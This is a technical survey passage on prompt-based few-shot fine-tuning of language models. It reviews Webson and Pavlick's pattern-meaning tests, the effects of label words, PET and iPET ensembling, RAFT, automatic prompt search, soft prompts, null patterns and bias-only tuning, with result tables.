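Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested whether the meaning of the added words matters. They wrote more than 30 patterns for RTE in five categories. There were ten instructive patterns and at least five of every other kind:

- instructive: `premise Are we justified in saying that "hypothesis"? ___`
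- moderately misleading, describing a related task: `premise Can that be paraphrased as: "hypothesis"? ___`
- extremely misleading, describing an unrelated task: `premise Is this a sports news? hypothesis ___`
- irrelevant: `premise Single-family zoning is bad for American cities. "hypothesis"? ___`
- null, with no added words: `premise ___ hypothesis`

The label words in this comparison were always "yes" and "no". Webson and Pavlick fixed the main patterns before seeing any results and used four seeds. Each seed also set the training sample, so all patterns saw the same examples with a given seed.

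The study tested one masked language model, ALBERT, along with T5, T0 and GPT-3. T5 generates text, and T0 is a version of T5 trained further on more than 60 datasets formatted with hundreds of human-written prompts. GPT-3 received its examples in the prompt. The table gives median accuracies for ALBERT and the three-billion-parameter versions of T5 and T0. Always answering "yes" would score 52.7%.

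| Category | ALBERT, 32 examples | T5, 32 | T0, 32 | ALBERT, 128 examples | T5, 128 | T0, 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructive | 70.2 | 62.3 | 75.5 | 78.3 | 80.0 | 83.0 |
| Irrelevant | 72.9 | 63.4 | 76.0 | 76.7 | 74.7 | 82.3 |
| Moderately misleading | 65.2 | 60.1 | 74.9 | 77.4 | 76.9 | 82.0 |
| Extremely misleading | 70.8 | 61.9 | 72.6 | 78.0 | 76.5 | 80.9 |
| Null | 63.2 | 59.4 | 69.7 | 73.3 | 66.6 | 72.4 |

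With 32 examples, an irrelevant pattern, such as a sentence about zoning or fish stock, worked at least as well as a description of the task. Webson and Pavlick report no practical difference between instructive and irrelevant patterns for any model that had seen labelled examples, whatever the number. This claim is a little too strong, because instructive patterns beat irrelevant ones by 5.2 points for T5 with 128 examples and by 4.3 points for GPT-3 with 16 examples in its prompt. Neither difference was statistically significant, but neither was small, and Webson and Pavlick base their own argument on the small size of the differences rather than on significance tests.

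The absolute scores are also somewhat too high, because for each run Webson and Pavlick kept the version of the model that did best on the same data they used for the final score. They did this for every category, so it should affect the comparison between categories less.

Misleading patterns did more harm than irrelevant ones, but not consistently. ALBERT did worse with moderately misleading patterns, while T0 did worse with extremely misleading ones. Most models did significantly better with instructive patterns than with at least one of the misleading categories.

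Null patterns did worst overall, but they varied widely. ALBERT allows the mask to go anywhere, and with `premise ___ hypothesis` it learned almost as quickly as with the average instructive pattern once it had 32 examples. Of the null patterns, `___ hypothesis premise` was second-best and `___ premise hypothesis` was worst. The low average scores for null patterns therefore don't rule out Logan and colleagues' proposal that a well-arranged one could be good enough.

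The irrelevant patterns still gave the models some cues, since they put quotation marks around the hypothesis and a question mark after it. When Webson and Pavlick removed these marks from the irrelevant patterns, the accuracy of ALBERT and T0 dropped substantially. Removing them from the instructive patterns made no significant difference to either model. For T5, the marks made no difference in irrelevant patterns, and removing them from instructive ones improved accuracy with 32 and 64 examples.

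Punctuation had the same effect on a pattern from Schick and Schütze. ALBERT learned poorly from `hypothesis ___ premise`, but after adding quotation marks and a question mark, as in `"hypothesis"? ___. "premise"`, it learned as quickly as with instructive patterns. Putting the hypothesis first lowered RoBERTa-large's score on SNLI by 14 points, so the effect of the order depends on the punctuation, the task or the model.

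Results also varied among sensible patterns. With 32 examples, ALBERT's scores had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across the instructive patterns and 2.4 across the irrelevant ones. Both groups used the same seeds and training samples, so most of the extra spread must come from differences between the ten instructive wordings, unless instructive patterns make training itself noisier. Median accuracy differed by only 2.7 points between the two categories, so the choice among reasonable instructions mattered more than whether the pattern contained an instruction.

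### Label words

Webson and Pavlick next kept the pattern fixed and changed the label words. They used 13 pairs, including "yes" and "no", near-equivalents such as "true" and "false", arbitrary pairs such as "cat" and "dog", and reversed pairs, in which "no" meant entailment and "yes" meant no entailment.

With ALBERT's best instructive pattern and 32 examples, reversing "yes" and "no" lowered median accuracy by 22.2 points, while the largest difference between the pattern categories in the same setting was 9.7 points. Even with sensible replacements such as "agree" and "disagree" or "good" and "bad", models learned much more slowly than with "yes" and "no", and needed 256 examples to catch up. With many of the arbitrary pairs, the models had trouble reaching 60% even with 64 examples and an instructive pattern.

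As a result, a misleading pattern with good label words could beat an instructive one with arbitrary words. T0 learned substantially faster from the irrelevant question `Does the paragraph start with "the"?` with "yes" and "no" than from a question about entailment with "cat" and "dog". A person would probably find the second prompt easier, because it takes only a few examples to work out that "cat" means yes.

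Arbitrary words do much less harm on an easier task. In a second part of their pilot, Gao and colleagues kept the pattern `a It was ___.` for film reviews and trained on 32 examples.

| Word for positive / negative | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| great / terrible | 92.7 | 0.9 |
| good / bad | 92.5 | 1.0 |
| cat / dog | 91.5 | 1.4 |
| dog / cat | 86.2 | 5.4 |
| terrible / great | 83.2 | 6.9 |

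Using "cat" for positive reviews and "dog" for negative ones lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points. Swapping "great" and "terrible" lowered it by 9.5 points and made the results far more variable, because training first had to undo each word's usual meaning. On SNLI, assigning "Maybe", "No" and "Yes" to the wrong labels lowered accuracy from 77.2% to 60.6%, a slightly larger drop than the worst change to the pattern caused.

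Le Scao and Rush ran a similar control, called a null verbalizer, in which they kept the patterns but replaced the label words with random first names. These names have nothing to do with the task until the model learns a meaning for them in training. The table gives each method's advantage, measured in labelled examples. CB is an entailment dataset with only 250 training examples.

| Task | Normal label words over classifier head | First names over classifier head | Normal label words over first names |
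|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 3,506 | 3,355 | 150 |
| BoolQ | 752 | 453 | 299 |
| MultiRC | 384 | 309 | 74 |
| CB | 90 | 12 | 78 |
| RTE | 282 | −122 | 404 |
| WiC | −424 | −70 | −354 |

On MNLI, prompting kept almost all of its advantage over the classifier head when the label words were meaningless. The estimates there cover much larger training sets, so the model had enough examples to learn what the words stood for. On CB, most of the advantage disappeared. On RTE, prompting with meaningless label words did worse than the classifier head, so the pattern did not help without suitable label words. Webson and Pavlick's finding that label words matter so much also comes from RTE, and it may be less extreme on other tasks.

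Even with first names, the model still had pretrained output vectors, which the classifier head lacks. These vectors, rather than the words of the pattern, may explain some or all of the advantage that remained on MNLI. Measuring how much the added words contributed would require another control that combines first names with a null pattern.

### Whether a pattern works as an instruction

With four training examples, ALBERT's median accuracy was 58.3% with instructive patterns and 63.0% with irrelevant ones. If a pattern helps by describing the task, as Schick and Schütze argued, instructive patterns should do better than irrelevant ones, most of all when there are few examples.

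Webson and Pavlick found that misleading patterns often did worse than the others, so the models don't seem to have simply ignored the added words. Weakness at the task may explain why instructions didn't help models without training, most of which scored only slightly above chance, but it can't explain the results of trained models that scored between 70% and 83%.

A simpler explanation is that the training examples replace the instruction. A model trained on 32 labelled sentence pairs can learn the task whatever instruction the pattern contains, because the loss rewards only the correct label word. The pattern can still arrange the input so that the label words fit the gap and the two sentences are easy to tell apart. That would account for the large effects of label words, sentence order and punctuation, and for the small effect of meaning. This is an inference, since none of these studies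 examined how the models use the pattern internally.

It also means that fine-tuning is a poor way to find out whether a model can follow instructions, because training may override instructions the model would otherwise have followed. Webson and Pavlick's tests without any examples are more informative here. The largest model with the most instruction training, T0++, did significantly better with instructive patterns than with each of the other categories. But it also scored 78% with a pattern about whether the hypothesis was grammatically correct, the same as with a proper question about entailment. All the sentences in RTE are grammatical, so a model that followed the grammar pattern would have answered "yes" every time and scored 52.7%.

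These results concern models from 2021 and earlier. They suggest that in pattern-based fine-tuning, describing the task more precisely helps little, while a poor choice of label words can lower scores by more than 20 points.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how much of the task the models had learned. Patterns make little difference when all the models are still close to chance, or when the task is so easy that all of them do well. They matter most in between, where accuracy is rising quickly and a pattern that speeds up learning a little gains many points. This fits Schick and Schütze's four tasks, where the two with small gaps were MNLI and AG's News. With ten examples, accuracy was close to the chance level of 33% on MNLI and already above 80% on AG's News.

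Webson and Pavlick's results show that there is no fixed number of examples beyond which the pattern stops mattering. For ALBERT, the gap between the best and worst categories was 7.4 points with four examples, about 11 with 16 and 5 with 128. The three-billion-parameter T5 needed more examples to learn the task, and its gap grew from 2.9 points with four examples to 13.4 with 128.

Sensitivity to the pattern also depends on the model. Schick and Schütze, Gao and colleagues, and Le Scao and Rush all used RoBERTa-large, so the model does not explain differences between their results. T0 and T5 are more informative to compare, because T0 is T5 with additional training on many prompts. With 128 examples, the standard deviation across instructive patterns and seeds was 6.3 points for T5 and 1.6 for T0. This suggests that earlier training on varied prompts makes the later choice of pattern less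 important, though part of the reduction may reflect T0's higher accuracy.

The studies also tried very different patterns. Gao and colleagues deliberately moved the mask and swapped the sentences, and these changes produced their large gaps. When they changed only the punctuation, the differences were as small as those of Le Scao and Rush. For entailment, Le Scao and Rush compared two patterns that differ only in punctuation and quotation marks:

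- `hypothesis? ___, premise`
- `"hypothesis"? ___. "premise"`

Both patterns have the same sentence order and mask position, so the experiment could not have detected the effects that Gao and colleagues found. On BoolQ, where the patterns differed in wording and in the position of the passage, Le Scao and Rush found a clear difference.

Finally, the studies measured different things. Schick and Schütze, like Gao and colleagues, asked how far apart patterns are on average, while Le Scao and Rush asked whether the pattern matters more than the seed in a single run. If one pattern is five points better on average and the standard deviation between runs is also five points, the better pattern would win only about 76% of individual comparisons, assuming normally distributed scores. Both groups could therefore be right about the same data.

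## Combining several hand-written patterns

A practitioner with 32 labelled examples and five plausible patterns can pick one pattern or use all five. Picking one is harder than it sounds because the only evidence about which is best comes from the same 32 examples.

### Picking one pattern from a few examples

In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) measured how well a few labelled examples can guide the choice of prompt. They call few-shot learning "true" when every decision, including the choice of prompt, uses only those few examples. Much earlier work did not meet this standard because researchers had chosen their prompts on large validation sets.

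They tested two standard selection rules, cross-validation and minimum description length. Both split the examples into parts and average the loss over them, but with minimum description length, the model predicts each part after learning only from the earlier ones.

A method has a short description length if it predicts each label well from the earlier ones, because the labels can then be stored in a short code. Methods that compress well tend to generalise well.

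In the main experiment, nine GPT models of 82 million to 175 billion parameters completed factual statements, such as a person's birthplace, after seeing five examples. The statements covered 41 kinds of fact, with an average of 12 candidate prompts for each. The prompts chosen by either rule scored 5 to 7 points below the best prompt and recovered only 20–40% of its advantage over the average one. For most model sizes, cross-validation beat a randomly chosen prompt only about 56% of the time, and there was a 27% chance of losing about 13 points. Neither more examples (up to 40) nor more computation consistently improved the results.

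These models took their examples in the prompt, with no weight updates, so the figures don't carry over directly to fine-tuning. Perez and colleagues tested fine-tuning with ADAPET, the PET variant that needs no unlabelled text. They kept one pattern per task and used 32 examples to choose among 16 combinations of stopping point and share of words to mask. Averaged over the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, a language-understanding benchmark, the combinations chosen by cross-validation scored 73.0 and those chosen by description length scored 73.4. A random combination would have scored 73.9 and the best one 77.2. Zheng and colleagues got a more useful signal from 64 examples. Neither study tested the selection of patterns alone, and there is little reason to expect that to be much easier.

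### How PET combines patterns

Schick and Schütze avoid the choice by using every pattern-verbalizer pair that seems sensible. The full PET procedure has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a separate masked language model for each pair on the labelled examples. Schick and Schütze train three per pair, with different seeds.
2. Let all these models score a large set of unlabelled texts, and turn their combined scores into a probability for each label.
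3. Train a new classifier on these texts and probabilities.

In the second step, the combined score of a label l for a text x is a weighted average over the pairs p:

s(l | x) = Σₚ w(p) · sₚ(l | x) / Σₚ w(p)

The weight w(p) is the accuracy that the pair achieves on the training examples before any fine-tuning. A softmax then gives the probabilities, with each score divided by a temperature T:

q(l | x) = exp( s(l | x) / T ) / Σₖ exp( s(k | x) / T ), with T = 2

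In an invented example, three models with weights of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6 score an unlabelled restaurant review. The first gives "great" a score of 6 and "terrible" a score of 1, the second gives 4 and 1, and the third gives 1 and 2. The weighted averages are 3.9 for "great" and 1.3 for "terrible", so "great" scores higher overall despite the third model's scores. An ordinary softmax converts these averages into a probability of 0.93 that the review is positive. Dividing the averages by 2 first lowers this to 0.79.

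These probabilities, called soft labels, preserve some of the ensemble's uncertainty, so a text on which the models disagree pulls the final classifier less strongly towards one label. Training one model to reproduce the outputs of others is called knowledge distillation.

The final classifier is a pretrained model with an ordinary classifier head. The head has too many untrained weights to learn from 32 examples, but here it trains on tens of thousands of texts, because Schick and Schütze collected 10,000 unlabelled texts per label. The classifier takes plain text as input, so it needs no pattern at test time, and the patterns affect its results only through the soft labels.

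The table gives accuracy (%) after training on ten labelled examples.

| Method | Yelp | AG's News | Yahoo | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single pair | 52.4 | 85.0 | 63.6 | 40.2 |
| All models combined, no final classifier | 51.7 | 87.0 | 62.8 | 40.6 |
| Full PET | 52.9 | 87.5 | 63.8 | 41.8 |
| Iterative PET (iPET) | 57.6 | 89.3 | 70.7 | 43.2 |

Full PET beat the worst single pair by 5 to 14 points and the best, which a practitioner could not have identified, by only 0.2 to 2.5. On Yelp and Yahoo, the combined models did not match the best pair until the final classifier added about a point. Weighting the models equally worked as well as weighting them by accuracy.

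The standard deviation of full PET over three runs was at most 0.2 points. This understates the noise, because the ensemble already pools the three seeds and the runs used the same ten labelled examples, so the figure mostly reflects variation from the last training step.

PET's lead over ordinary fine-tuning could come partly from its use of unlabelled text. To check this on Yelp, Schick and Schütze further pretrained RoBERTa on restaurant reviews before fine-tuning it with a classifier head. The extra pretraining helped, but the model still performed clearly worse than PET.

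### Training in generations

In basic PET the models never learn from one another, and a weak pattern can put wrong labels into the final training set. The iterative version, iPET, retrains the models several times on growing sets of examples before the final step. Each generation works as follows:

1. For each model, draw a random quarter of the other models.
2. Let this group label the unlabelled texts, and draw new training examples from them, favouring texts on which the group is confident.
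3. Add these to the original labelled examples, keeping the proportions of the labels, so that the training set is five times as large as in the previous generation.
4. Retrain the model on its new set, with its own pattern.

The sets start at ten examples and grow to 50, 250 and 1,250. Each model learns from a different group, so the models get different sets. Confidence is a rough guide to correctness.

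With ten labelled examples, iPET improved on PET by 4.7 points on Yelp and 6.9 on Yahoo, but by less than two points on the other tasks. When Schick and Schütze skipped two generations and went straight to a large training set instead of growing it gradually, accuracy was clearly lower, probably because the early models mislabelled too many texts.

iPET can also start with no labelled examples, using untrained models as the first generation. Without labels, it reached 87.5% on AG's News, slightly more than ordinary fine-tuning with 1,000 labels. On MNLI it reached 53.6%, ten points more than when it started with ten labelled examples, which suggests that ten examples of a hard task can be a worse starting point than none.

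### What still depends on the patterns

Schick and Schütze (2020), in *It's Not Just Size That Matters*, tested whether PET can make up for a poor set of patterns. They trained ALBERT on 32 examples per task with their own patterns, with the single pattern-verbalizer pair that GPT-3's developers had used, and with both together. On RTE, their own patterns scored 69.8%, the GPT-3 pair 71.8% and the combination 74.7%. On MultiRC, the model judged every candidate answer correctly for 37.9%, 25.4% and 39.1% of questions, respectively. The combination did best on both tasks, although the GPT-3 pair was better than their own patterns on RTE and worse on MultiRC.

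PET remains sensitive to its patterns. Adding one pair raised the RTE score by 4.9 points, so two people who wrote different sets could get noticeably different classifiers.

Combining patterns also does not remove the effect of the training sample. The combined models' average scores over three tasks were 68.0, 63.2 and 67.6 for three different draws of 32 training examples. Schick and Schütze left the final classifier out of this comparison so that the unlabelled texts could not influence it.

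With Schick and Schütze's own patterns, the combined models in this study averaged 68.0 over the three tasks, and the distilled classifier averaged 66.6. The difference comes entirely from CB's F1 score, which counts rare labels as heavily as common ones. On RTE the classifier was 3.4 points better. The main reason to distil is therefore practical, because an ensemble with three models per pair has to run all of them on every new text, while the classifier is a single model.

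Tam and colleagues found that full PET and the best single pattern scored practically the same on SuperGLUE, at 74.1 and 74.2. But they chose the best pattern using the same validation data on which they scored it. Their result therefore supports using PET to get about the best pattern's accuracy when the best pattern is unknown. It also suggests that someone with a large validation set could skip the unlabelled text and the ensemble.

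### Twenty-three patterns per task

Four or six patterns are too few to show how PET copes with a wide choice. Schick and Schütze (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts*, wrote 23 patterns for each of three tasks, AG's News, Yelp and Yahoo. They sorted them into four groups, shown here with examples for a restaurant review a:

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Null | `a ___` |
| Punctuation | `( ___ ) a` |
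| Short prompt | `a All in all, it was ___.` |
| Question and answer | `a Question: What does the customer think of this restaurant? Answer: It is ___.` |

All patterns for a task shared the same label words. Schick and Schütze trained RoBERTa-base, the smaller version of the model, on 10 or 100 labelled examples and repeated everything with five training samples. PET also received 1,000 unlabelled texts. They had no development set, but they detected failed runs with two checks that need no extra labels. They restarted a model with another seed if it got less than half of its training examples right or predicted the same label for every text.

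The groups ranked in the same order by average score on every task and with both sample sizes, from null patterns (worst) through punctuation and short prompts to questions (best). With few exceptions, the order also held for BERT, ALBERT and larger models. Individual patterns also ranked similarly across models, with rank correlations of at least 0.7 in all but one case. Practitioners can therefore choose a reasonable default format from results on other tasks and models, which they can't do from 32 examples alone.

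This doesn't necessarily contradict Webson and Pavlick, who found that sentences about unrelated subjects worked as well as instructions. The question patterns differ from the others in form as well as meaning. The words `Question:` and `Answer:` mark where the input ends and where a reply belongs, and they would do so around an irrelevant question too. Schick and Schütze did not test irrelevant questions, so their ranking doesn't show that the models followed the instruction. The tasks also differ, since RTE involves comparing two sentences while these three ask for a topic or a rating.

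PET beat the best of the 23 patterns on all three tasks and with both sample sizes. iPET did better than PET with ten examples but worse with 100, perhaps because 1,000 unlabelled texts were too few for iPET.

To see how many patterns are needed, Schick and Schütze put the 23 patterns in ten random orders and ran PET with the first one, two, three, four or five patterns from each. Four patterns performed nearly as well as all 23. Because the reported results are averages over the ten orders, they don't show how much performance varies between sets of four.

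PET with one pattern did much better than the average model trained on a single pattern. With one pattern there is nothing to combine, so the gain must come from distillation, the step that trains the final classifier on unlabelled text. Comparing PET with the best single pattern is not entirely fair, because only PET has this extra step. A fairer test would distil the best single pattern too. Without that test, we can't tell how much of PET's lead comes from combining patterns.

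In another experiment, Schick and Schütze started with three good patterns and added deliberately bad pairs, which put random tokens around the input and used random words for the labels. Accuracy hardly changed even when more than half of the pairs were bad. The weights partly explain this, since a meaningless pair should score near chance on the training examples before fine-tuning and so count for less. Random pairs are also likely to make unrelated errors, which tend to cancel in an average. Patterns that share a flaw, such as an unhelpful order of the inputs, would make similar errors, which averaging would not remove. The experiment shows that PET tolerates a few useless patterns among good ones, but it does not show that PET would do well if the person writing the patterns made the same mistake in several of them.

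### RAFT, a test with no development set

Researchers can tune a method on an academic dataset without meaning to, because labels for thousands of further examples are available. *RAFT* (2021) is a benchmark designed to prevent this, with 11 practical classification tasks such as spotting reports of adverse drug effects and sorting customers' questions to a bank. Each task has 50 labelled examples and no development set, and the test labels are secret.

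Schick and Schütze applied the lessons of their 23-pattern study. They used only question patterns, with four pattern-verbalizer pairs per task, and trained three ALBERT models for each pair. Most of the wording came from the benchmark's own instructions. For drug effects, one pattern was:

`a Question: Is this sentence related to an adverse drug effect (ADE)? Answer: ___.`

The banking task has 77 labels, too many to represent each with a natural single word. The task was therefore turned into a yes-or-no question about each label, which takes 77 passes through the model for every text. The final classifier learned to choose among all 77 labels in one pass.

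PET's average F1 score was 69.6 out of 100. GPT-3 with examples in its prompt averaged 62.7, and people without special training averaged 73.5. PET came close to the human score on seven of the 11 tasks, but the result on one of those seven means little, because 49 of the task's 50 training examples have the same label and people scored lower than they would have by always giving the most common answer. PET scored well below people on detecting hate speech in tweets (48.3 compared with 72.2).

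The unlabelled texts used to train the final classifier were the test texts. RAFT's rules allow this, and it is realistic for sorting a fixed archive, but less so for classifying texts that arrive later. GPT-3 did not have this additional material. *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data* (2024) argues more broadly that few-shot methods may differ as much in how they use unlabelled text as in how they use labelled examples. Because the test labels were secret, Schick and Schütze also could not test a single pattern for comparison. The RAFT results therefore show that the whole procedure works without tuning, but not how much combining patterns contributed.

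PET soon lost its lead to T-Few, which trains a small number of added weights in a version of T0. *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022) reports 75.8% for T-Few, the first method to pass the human score. T-Few used the standard prompts supplied with the benchmark.

### The cost in computing, text and human effort

On the single graphics card that Schick and Schütze used in 2020, fine-tuning one model took about an hour, labelling the unlabelled texts took 15 to 30 minutes per model, and training the final classifier took two hours. The four Yelp patterns, with three models each, would take 17 to 20 hours, compared with one hour for a single model. iPET trains all 12 models again in every generation. The extra training time is reasonable for a classifier that will run for months, and the finished classifier takes no more compute to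 run than any other model of its size.

Training a single model on many patterns takes less compute than training a separate model for each. *Contrastive Learning for Prompt-Based Few-Shot Language Learners* (2022) trains one model on each example in 20 automatically generated patterns, with an extra loss term that uses these versions as different views of the same input. This model scored 0.1 to 2.7 points higher than an ensemble of 20 separately trained models in six comparisons, although most of the differences were within one standard deviation. It still makes its predictions with one main pattern, so the user still has to choose one.

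Unlabelled text is easy to find for reviews or news, but not for every task. Tam and colleagues point out that human annotators had to match the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ with suitable passages, so even an unlabelled example requires human work. A small supply of unlabelled text may also help less. In *Revisiting Self-Training for Few-Shot Learning of Language Model* (2021), a re-implementation of PET with only four unlabelled texts per labelled one averaged 80.8 over six tasks, compared with 80.3 for a single prompted model without unlabelled text.

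Generated text can replace missing real text. In the 23-pattern study, Schick and Schütze used GPT-2 to generate at least 10,000 new inputs from prompts containing one or two real ones. Accuracy stayed within one point of the result with real text, except for iPET on Yahoo with ten examples.

PET also needs a person who understands the task and the language well enough to write several patterns and choose label words. Writing four patterns takes little work, and choosing the label words seems harder to automate. Schick and Schütze tried a search that picks label words from the training data. With 50 labelled examples, its words scored 1.3 points lower than hand-picked ones on AG's News, 4.8 on Yelp, 8.0 on Yahoo and 11.3 on MNLI.

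Researchers still accept these drawbacks where labelled data is scarce. *ALPET* (2025) combines PET with a method for choosing which examples to label, and uses the combination to find statements that need a citation in smaller Wikipedia language editions. *BnBERT-iPET* (2026) applies the iterative version of PET to Bengali.

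## Leaving the pattern out or learning it as part of the input

PET removes the need to choose one pattern, but someone still has to write several. Other methods avoid this by searching for the added words automatically, by replacing them with learned vectors that don't correspond to any words, or by using a null pattern, which adds only the mask token.

### Searching for the words

*AutoPrompt* (2020) describes an early search method for masked language models. The method starts from a template such as `a ___ T T T b`, where each T is a placeholder. It fills the placeholders with tokens, then improves those tokens step by step while keeping the model's weights fixed.

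Running the model on every token in the vocabulary at every position would take too long, so the program makes a shortlist. Let e(t) be the input vector of the current token t, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to that vector. Replacing t with another token w changes the loss by approximately

(e(w) − e(t)) · g

The program computes this estimate for the whole vocabulary, runs the model only on the most promising candidates, and keeps the one that works best on a separate batch of examples.

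The results rarely look like language. *Evaluating the Robustness of Discrete Prompts* (Ishibashi, Bollegala and colleagues, 2023) gives the example `X PA communerug speaks proper Y`, where X is a person and Y is the person's native language. With this prompt, BERT produced the right language in 84.9% of cases, compared with 74.5% for `The native language of X is Y`.

AutoPrompt can also choose the label words from the training data, but this works badly when there is little data. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Automated Prompting*, ran it on film reviews. With eight examples per class, AutoPrompt chose "impunity" for negative reviews and the fragment "ASHINGTON" for positive ones. With 1,000 examples per class, it chose "worse" and "Excellent".

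Gao and colleagues developed a search that produces more natural text, because T5 writes the patterns:

1. Place the label word next to each training example, with gaps around it, as in `a [gap] great [gap]`.
2. Let T5 fill the gaps. Add up the log-probabilities that T5 gives a candidate wording over all training examples, and keep around 100 wordings with high totals.
3. Replace the label word with a mask, fine-tune a model with each wording, and keep the wording with the best development score.

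For film reviews, the search found `a A ___ one.`, and for SNLI it found `a. ___, no, b`, with an odd extra "no". With 16 examples per class, the generated patterns scored higher than Gao and colleagues' hand-written ones on nine of 15 tasks and lower on four. The gains were largest on RTE (73.9 compared with 69.1) and CoLA, a grammar task. The spread over training samples fell on eight tasks and rose on six, so the search did not make training reliably more stable. It does make extra patterns easy to produce, and combining 20 of them gave 72.7% on MNLI, compared with 71.9% for PET's four hand-written ones.

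### Training vectors in place of words

A language model first turns every token into an input vector. A written pattern can use only the vectors of existing tokens, whereas a soft prompt consists of vectors that training can set to any values. For two inputs a and b, the model might receive

e(a), h₁, …, hₘ, e(mask), e(b)

where e gives the ordinary input vectors and h₁ to hₘ are the soft prompt. Gradient descent adjusts these vectors in the same way as it adjusts weights, so there is no need to search through a vocabulary. Ten such vectors add 10,240 trainable numbers to RoBERTa-large. The rest of the model can stay frozen or train along with them.

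Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *GPT Understands, Too*, introduced a version called P-tuning. They thought that vectors trained directly from random values might get stuck near a poor solution, and that neighbouring vectors should depend on one another, as words in a sentence do. They therefore trained a small network to generate the vectors, then discarded it and kept only its output.

P-tuning worked well on a frozen model when Liu and colleagues tested recall of facts, though this was not a few-shot test. The frozen BERT-base completed 31.7% of statements correctly with hand-written patterns, 45.2% with AutoPrompt and 52.3% with P-tuning. Fine-tuning the whole model with hand-written patterns gave 52.1%.

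In their few-shot experiments, Liu and colleagues trained the vectors and the model's weights together. They used ALBERT with 32 training and 32 development examples per task. On RTE, P-tuning scored 76.5%, compared with 62.1% for the average hand-written pattern and 65.7% for the best. It also beat the average pattern on the other six tasks.

The size of that lead is uncertain. In a separate comparison on RTE, one hand-written pattern reached 70.2%, which cuts the gap to 6.3 points. Liu and colleagues also trained P-tuning for 3,500 steps, compared with Schick and Schütze's 250, and it is unclear whether they trained the models with hand-written patterns for as long. They report a spread for the hand-written patterns but none for P-tuning, so the results show that P-tuning scored higher, but not that it is more stable.

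In the same comparison, two hand-written patterns both scored 53.1% on the 32 development examples, but one scored 57.2% on the full validation set and the other 70.2%.

*Differentiable Prompt Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduces DART, which learns vectors for the label words as well as the pattern. It uses spare tokens in the model's vocabulary for both and trains their vectors together with the rest of the model. Instead of P-tuning's extra network, DART adds a second loss for predicting a hidden word of the input when the correct label fills the mask position. The total loss is the classification loss plus λ times this second loss, where λ is a hyperparameter.

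Zhang and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' setup with RoBERTa-large, so DART's scores can be compared with Gao and colleagues' scores for hand-written patterns. On SST-2, DART scored 93.5 and the hand-written pattern scored 92.7. On TREC, which sorts questions by type, the scores were 87.1 and 84.8. On Subj, which separates subjective from objective sentences, they were 90.7 and 91.2. Most of these differences are about one standard deviation.

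Learning the labels helped more than learning the pattern. On SemEval, where the model names the relation between two nouns, DART scored 67.2 with 16 examples per class, 66.3 without the learned pattern, and 62.5 without the learned labels. Many relations have no obvious one-word name, so a good verbalizer is hard to write by hand. The result fits the earlier evidence that label words matter more than the wording around them.

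### Null patterns

Logan, Balažević and colleagues (2022), in *Cutting Down on Prompts and Parameters*, asked whether fine-tuning needs a pattern at all. They trained RoBERTa-large and ALBERT on eight tasks, with 16 training and 16 development examples per class. They chose settings by cross-validation and repeated each experiment with ten seeds. According to the 2021 preprint, each seed drew a different set of examples. According to the published version, the seeds varied the initial weights. If so, the results would not reflect chance differences between training samples.

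They compared six kinds of prompt, in each case training all the model's weights:

- a pattern and label words from earlier work, by Schick and Schütze or Gao and colleagues
- a pattern and label words that Logan and colleagues wrote by intuition and did not revise
- the pattern from earlier work with its words replaced by trainable vectors, which started from random values
- a null pattern with the label words from earlier work
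- the pattern from earlier work with random tokens as label words
- a null pattern with random tokens as label words

The patterns from earlier work did best on average with both models. Null patterns and trained vectors often came close, especially with RoBERTa, and both did better than the patterns written by intuition. The comparison with intuitive patterns is the relevant one for a practitioner with no validation data, since earlier researchers may have refined their patterns on large validation sets. But the intuitive prompts also used different label words, such as "good" and "bad" instead of "great" and "terrible", and most of them put the mask at the end. The words in their patterns may therefore have little to do with their worse results.

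Combining a null pattern with random label words removes everything a person would contribute except the arrangement of the input, a control that Le Scao and Rush's experiment with first names lacked. This combination still did significantly better than a classifier head on three datasets with RoBERTa and five with ALBERT, so some of the advantage of pattern-based fine-tuning must come from predicting at a mask with pretrained output vectors.

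### Training only the prompt or only the biases

Fine-tuning every weight means storing a full copy of the model for each task. Logan and colleagues looked for a method that needed less storage and first tried training only the prompt, with RoBERTa frozen. They tested AutoPrompt, which three of them had helped develop, and soft prompts of two lengths, either 20 vectors or one vector for each token in the written pattern.

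All three did poorly. On average they did worse than hand-written prompts with worked examples and no training, and on CB they fell about 40 points short of fine-tuning. Logan and colleagues suggest that model size may explain why others reported good results, since earlier work found that prompt-only training gets worse as models shrink.

Bias-only tuning, or BitFit, was much more successful. Most layers in these models multiply their input by a matrix and then add a vector of bias terms. BitFit trains only the bias terms, about 100,000 numbers, or 0.1% of the model. With the patterns from earlier work, it had the highest average accuracy of all the methods tested on RoBERTa, including full fine-tuning and adapters with about ten million trainable parameters. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues later included both soft prompts and bias-only tuning among the baselines for their adapter method.

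The table gives some of Logan and colleagues' final results. QNLI is the task of deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The scores are accuracies, except for CB, which uses F1. The averages cover all eight tasks, including two paraphrase tasks not shown.

| Task | RoBERTa, all weights: pattern / null | RoBERTa, biases only: pattern / null | ALBERT, all weights: pattern / null | ALBERT, biases only: pattern / null |
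|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 63.9 / 59.9 | 66.7 / 67.2 | 73.5 / 53.7 | 77.2 / 52.8 |
| CB | 90.6 / 91.2 | 89.8 / 90.6 | 91.1 / 89.4 | 86.7 / 86.3 |
| MNLI | 66.5 / 61.6 | 69.3 / 67.5 | 65.0 / 58.2 | 64.6 / 55.3 |
| QNLI | 57.4 / 65.8 | 62.3 / 66.4 | 73.9 / 67.3 | 73.1 / 63.8 |
| RTE | 68.8 / 54.6 | 64.9 / 65.4 | 61.4 / 59.2 | 58.6 / 57.2 |
| SST-2 | 92.6 / 83.8 | 92.1 / 89.6 | 93.2 / 91.5 | 92.0 / 89.7 |
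| Average | 72.1 / 69.9 | 72.6 / 72.5 | 74.2 / 70.0 | 74.2 / 65.4 |

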